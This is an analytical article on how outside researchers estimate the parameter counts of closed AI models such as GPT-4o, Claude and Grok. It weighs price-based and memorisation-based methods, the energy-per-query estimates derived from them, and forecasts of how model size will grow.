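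The change mattered because small models often guess wrongly on hard questions. Raising their scores made the line flatter, and on a flatter line the same lead in accuracy corresponds to many more parameters. The two researchers let the scores go negative and removed 131 questions they judged ambiguous or incorrect. They then estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They presented this figure as evidence that the method was fragile, not as a better estimate.

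Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 flawed questions and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It also shows that scoring the same answers under different rules puts GPT-5.5 anywhere from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion.

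### What the revised method gives for GPT-4o

In the revised version, GPT-4o answered an average of 65.4% of the questions correctly across the seven levels. Li doesn't list a size for it, but the formula gives about 390 billion parameters, roughly half the original estimate. Li's usual margin of a factor of 3.2 in either direction gives a range of about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. That range includes both Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and the size of DeepSeek-V3.

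GPT-4's leaked size provides a rough check on the same formula. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, only a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2%, or just over 1 trillion. These estimates support Erdil's view that GPT-4o was smaller than both predecessors, but they make it only about 1.6 times smaller than GPT-4, whereas his estimate of 200 billion is nine times smaller than the leaked total. If the leak is right and the formula underestimates both GPT-4 and GPT-4o by the same factor, GPT-4o had over a trillion parameters.

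The formula's errors are even larger for some models of known size. It gives 58 billion parameters for Hermes 4, which has 405 billion, and 1.5 trillion for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is much closer, at 642 billion against a true size of 671 billion.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters each, Grok 4.20 has 0.5 trillion and Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion. Because these figures come from the developer, they are better evidence than a leak, but they are weaker than published parameters. Li's estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3, 2.0 trillion for Grok 4 and 0.69 trillion for Grok 4.20. The estimates agree with Musk that Grok 4.20 is the smallest of the three, but they make the older models about three times its size, while his figures make them six times its size. Musk's figures for these three models are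 within Li's 90% intervals, though the top of each interval is ten times the bottom.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić tested how well models had memorized 37 well-known texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. Given a passage of 4 to 24 tokens, each model had to supply the next word. Larger models did better. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in training data should affect the results less than they do in tests of obscure facts.

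Nikolić combined each model's results into a single score and fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić therefore halves the curve's estimate to get a cautious lower bound. Nikolić also uses a statistical test to find the largest dense model that the closed model clearly outperforms, takes that model's size as a second lower bound, and reports the higher of the two.

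For GPT-4o, the curve gives 139 billion parameters and the final lower bound is 111 billion. The method was designed for dense models and underestimates mixtures of experts. In tests on 16 open-weight mixtures, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. If GPT-4o was a mixture of experts and its bound fell within that range, it had between about 130 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

The table compares the figures for the two models.

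| Source | Evidence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Price and speed | about 200 billion | about 400 billion |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Price alone | at most about 2 trillion, if dense | at most about 2.8 trillion, if dense |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Public articles | about 200 billion | about 175 billion |
| Li, revised version | Recall of obscure facts | about 390 billion (calculated from its score) | not listed |
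| Nikolić | Recall of famous texts | at least 111 billion | not tested |

### Which errors the methods share

A developer's markup, batch size, choice of chips and use of speculative decoding don't affect which facts a model can recall, so the memory tests avoid the main sources of error in Erdil's method. They also don't rely on the leaked design of GPT-4, which Erdil used for his cost curves. If their estimates closely matched his, that would be real evidence for his figures.

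Estimates based on Li's questions have their own sources of error, above all how developers train models to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% when it answered directly and 61.6% when it reasoned first, a drop Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals. Those scores correspond to estimates of 1.1 trillion and 225 billion parameters for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level, and its overall score corresponds to only 49 billion parameters. Li treats such results as lower bounds.

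All these methods, including the price studies, are calibrated on open-weight models and assume that closed models follow the same pattern. That assumption could fail for the memory tests if a developer trained on unusual data, and it fails for prices when the markup is high.

The two memory tests can also disagree with each other. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion parameters, about 45 times the figure the formula gives for Claude Sonnet 4. Nikolić's curve reverses the order, putting GPT-4.1 at 122 billion and Sonnet 4 at 572 billion. Part of the difference probably comes from how often each model declines to answer. GPT-4.1 almost always answers, even when it has to guess, and Li's revised scoring gives credit for lucky guesses. Sonnet 4 often declines, so it gets no credit for facts it may have stored.

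## How were the estimates used, and how did the forecasts fare?

Erdil called his figures rough, and the one for Sonnet a guess. People who repeated the figures left out much of this caution. The Decoder presented both sizes as "new research from EpochAI" and omitted his warning that they could be off by a factor of 2. It also reported that he expected model sizes to grow less than tenfold in three years, but not that he gave this only a 60% chance. In 2026, a reader commenting on Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a forecast on the forum LessWrong, stated as fact that Sonnet has 400 billion parameters.

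The margin of error also came to seem more certain. Li describes estimation from price and speed as the standard way to size closed models, and says it has a narrower interval than the recall test's threefold one. But Li derived the threefold interval from tests on models of known size, whereas Erdil's factor of 2 for estimates from price and speed was his own judgement.

On the website LifeArchitect, Thompson (2026) cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an outside check on his own figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The sentence he quotes is about GPT-4o, and Erdil's post never mentions o1. The estimate would apply to o1 only if OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o without changing its size. Even then, it would not be a fully independent check, because Thompson also uses prices as an input. His page also reproduces Li's original estimate for o1 of 3.5 trillion parameters,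 more than 17 times the 200 billion.

### From parameters to watt-hours

Epoch AI used the GPT-4o estimate to work out how much energy ChatGPT consumes. A common claim put this at 3 watt-hours per query, ten times as much as a Google search. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), which credits Erdil with substantial help, arrived at about 0.3 watt-hours. The calculation has the form

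energy per query = 2 × active parameters × tokens × power / (peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that it achieves in practice. Epoch took the top of Erdil's range, 400 billion total parameters, and assumed that a quarter were active. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations. An H100 would need 0.1 seconds for this at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or about one second at 10% utilisation. Epoch assumed 1,500 watts per GPU, including the rest of the data centre, and an average draw of 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours.

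Doubling the active parameters doubles the estimated energy per query. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and was dense, a query would take about 0.6 watt-hours. If it instead had the same ratio of active to total parameters as in the GPT-4 leak, only 35 billion would be active and a query would take about 0.1 watt-hours. Uncertainty about sparsity therefore affects the energy estimate more than Erdil's factor of 2.

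Epoch's conclusion that 3 watt-hours was too high does not depend much on the size estimate. The older calculation assumed 175 billion parameters, and putting that number into Epoch's formula gives 0.5 watt-hours. Epoch attributed most of the difference to text length, since the older calculation assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query.

Prices enter the calculation a second time, through utilisation. Epoch calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would cost $0.22 per million tokens on H100s running at full speed, while providers charged $3.50 on average. Assuming providers made no profit, their GPUs achieved about 6% of their peak speed, which Epoch rounded to 10%. If providers made a profit, utilisation was higher and the energy per query lower. Epoch found that energy per query could range from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, depending on the assumptions about size, utilisation and length.

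Altman wrote in a blog post on 10 June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed an actual figure but noted that a lot of information was missing. Altman didn't say which models the average covered or what counted as a query.

The two numbers are close, which supports Epoch's order of magnitude but doesn't confirm the size of GPT-4o. Epoch had deliberately chosen a large model and a long answer. With Erdil's central estimate of 200 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and the average answer of about 270 tokens that Epoch cited, the same formula gives 0.08 watt-hours, less than a quarter of Altman's figure. A model with 35 billion active parameters would also match Altman's figure if the average answer were about 1,700 tokens long.

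### Did the next generation outgrow GPT-4?

Erdil ended his post with two forecasts. He expected the next generation of models, corresponding to GPT-5 and Claude 4 (or to Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released), in the first half of 2025. He thought it about 80% likely that most of these models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about 60% likely that frontier model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after they first came out.

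The table compares the main candidates with GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Release | Evidence on total parameters | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion, according to Musk | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | not disclosed; very high price | probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | not disclosed; Li estimates 0.9–9.6 trillion | unclear |
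| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion, published by Meta | no |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | not disclosed; Musk has said 5 trillion for Opus | probably |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | not disclosed; Li estimates 0.6–6.3 trillion | unclear |

Grok 3 is the only clear success, and the evidence for it is a remark Musk made in November 2025 about his own company's models. Meta also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, but did not release it.

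The evidence for GPT-4.5's size is mainly its price. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thought the model's token prices probably reflected its size, since OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the original GPT-4o. The output price was also 2.5 times GPT-4's. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same systems as GPT-4. This suggests a larger training run, but not necessarily a larger model.

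Musk's figure for Opus is a rival's claim, and Li's recall test does little to check it. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.1%, which corresponds to about 50 billion parameters. The test puts its successor, Opus 4.1, at about 850 billion when it reasons before answering, though Anthropic described that model as an update to the later stages of training. Both results probably reflect how often the models decline to answer more than they reflect the models' size.

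GPT-5 is the hardest case to judge, although Erdil named it as an example of the next generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. That model could still be larger than GPT-4, and Thompson guesses that it has 3 trillion parameters.

The forecast's wording is ambiguous, since "most" could mean most models or most developers. If only the largest model each developer released in the first half of 2025 counts, the forecast probably came true, with Meta as the clear exception. If every new model counts, including mid-sized ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, nobody outside the companies can tell whether it did. It's also unclear whether GPT-4.5 belongs to the next generation. Its name suggests an intermediate step, but Epoch thought OpenAI had probably meant it to be GPT-5.

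Erdil also didn't say in the forecast whether he meant total or active parameters. Counting active parameters would make the forecast look much worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion total parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, less than a fifth of GPT-4's leaked 277 billion.

### Did OpenAI keep GPT-4o's base model?

It would be much clearer whether the forecast held for GPT-5 if OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o. Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, a stage called pre-training, and then adapt it with further training that normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged. A GPT-5 made from GPT-4o's base would therefore be the same size as GPT-4o. In that case, if Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is even roughly right, the forecast failed for OpenAI's main model.

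In August 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* that every OpenAI model from o1 to GPT-5.5 used a base from the GPT-4o era. The article relies largely on social media rumours and contradicts itself, since it also calls "Spud", the code name of GPT-5.5, an earlier pre-trained base in its own right. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* contradicts the claim about GPT-5.5, describing the model as OpenAI's first with a fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. Nesov guesses more narrowly that GPT-4o's base probably became o3 and later GPT-5.1.

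In a relevant test, Li takes obscure questions that two models both get wrong and counts how often their wrong answers match. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share their parameters, agreed on 56% of such questions, while models from different companies almost never agree. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each model agreed with the next on fewer than 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the base or changed it substantially each time. Each comparison uses only 11 to 48 questions, so the result is suggestive at best. The claim that one base lasted until GPT-5.5 is probably wrong, but it is still unclear whether GPT-5 started from GPT-4o's base.

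### Will model sizes grow tenfold by 2028?

The three-year period in Erdil's other forecast ends between February and August 2028, depending on which release it is counted from. The starting size matters even more. A tenfold increase from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would be 30 trillion, while the same increase from Opus 4 would be 50 trillion if that model had 5 trillion.

By late 2026 there were many reports of models with several trillion parameters, but few came from the developers.

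| Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | published by the developer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | press report on a released model |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk, about his own company's model |
| Claude Opus | 5 trillion | Musk, about a rival's model |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 5 trillion | industry estimates in the press |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 8 trillion | industry estimates in the press |
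| GPT-6 | about 10 trillion | rumour before release |
| ByteDance model in training | up to 10 trillion | unnamed people in a press report |

The figures for Kimi K3, Fable, Mythos and ByteDance come from *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, an August 2026 Free Press Journal article relaying a Financial Times report. The newspaper could not independently verify the ByteDance details, and the final size could still change. Li estimates that Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, which is compatible with the industry figure but does little to confirm it.

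If these reports are accurate, the largest models have 8 to 10 trillion parameters, about three times as many as Grok 3 had 18 months earlier. Another 18 months of growth at the same pace would make the largest models 7 to 11 times Grok 3's size, a range that includes Erdil's threshold.

The supply of computing power suggests a similar pace. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You said that a hundredfold increase in training computation every three years might be feasible, though it would require computing capacity to grow fivefold each year. Under the Chinchilla laws, parameters and training text grow in about equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation makes a model about ten times larger. Greater sparsity would allow the total parameter count to grow faster.

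Nesov expects much faster growth, from about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. Nesov starts from how much memory linked chips have and how quickly they can read it. The largest model practical at a reasonable output speed grew from 1.3 trillion parameters on the H100 systems of 2023 to 27 trillion on the Blackwell systems of 2025, if the provider stores each parameter in 4 bits. Nesov argues that developers will have little reason to stay far below such limits, because cost depends mostly on active parameters and on the stored results for earlier text. Nesov acknowledges, however, that the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the training text it ideally needs.

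The disagreement is largely about cost. Erdil thought 2024 hardware could serve a GPT-4 scaled up to 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10–20 tokens per second. He expected few customers to pay that much, and guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by using more computation for reasoning. Nesov suggests $165 for the model with 240 trillion parameters, because it would activate only one parameter in 30 and run on newer chips. If large models become that cheap, Erdil loses his main reason for expecting slow growth. The reports from 2026 fit his forecast so far, and 60% still looks like a reasonable probability.

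### What the method offers forecasters

Taking an outside view means forecasting from trends or comparable cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The growth trend up to GPT-4 pointed to nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but reports of models that large appeared only about two years later. Prices gave an early warning that the trend had broken, since GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at half GPT-4 Turbo's price per output token.

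However, prices and speeds are evidence only about models already on sale, such as GPT-4o, so Erdil had to predict the size of the next ones from his view of why models had shrunk. He expected those pressures to ease. Instead, developers found that a little more reasoning training could replace a great deal of pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of reasoning training made a $20 million base model as good as a $200 million one. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something quickly, and Epoch thinks this is why it chose a smaller model for GPT-5.

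A later increase in size can also be hard to detect from outside. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 responded as fast as GPT-5.4. The square-root rule would therefore give the two models the same size, but Li estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4. If Li is even roughly right, better hardware or software kept the speed the same despite a fourfold increase in size.

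Using prices to judge whether a size forecast came true is also a problem, because prices depend partly on markup. The table above lists GPT-4.5 as "probably larger" mainly because OpenAI charged so much for it. If OpenAI had chosen a higher markup, the model would look larger and Erdil's forecast would look better, even with the same number of parameters.

The same circularity affects Musk's figure for Opus. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China*, found the figure plausible for two reasons. The commenter assumed that Mythos 5 had 10 trillion parameters and expected Opus 4 to be half that size, and Anthropic charged half as much for Opus 4's input tokens. But a price ratio of two fits 2 and 4 trillion just as well as 5 and 10 trillion, and it reflects size only if Anthropic applied the same markup to both models. A price also can't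 independently confirm a size that someone inferred from prices. Developers can settle such forecasts by disclosing model sizes. Recall tests at least rely on different evidence, but their intervals are often too wide to determine whether a model is larger than GPT-4.
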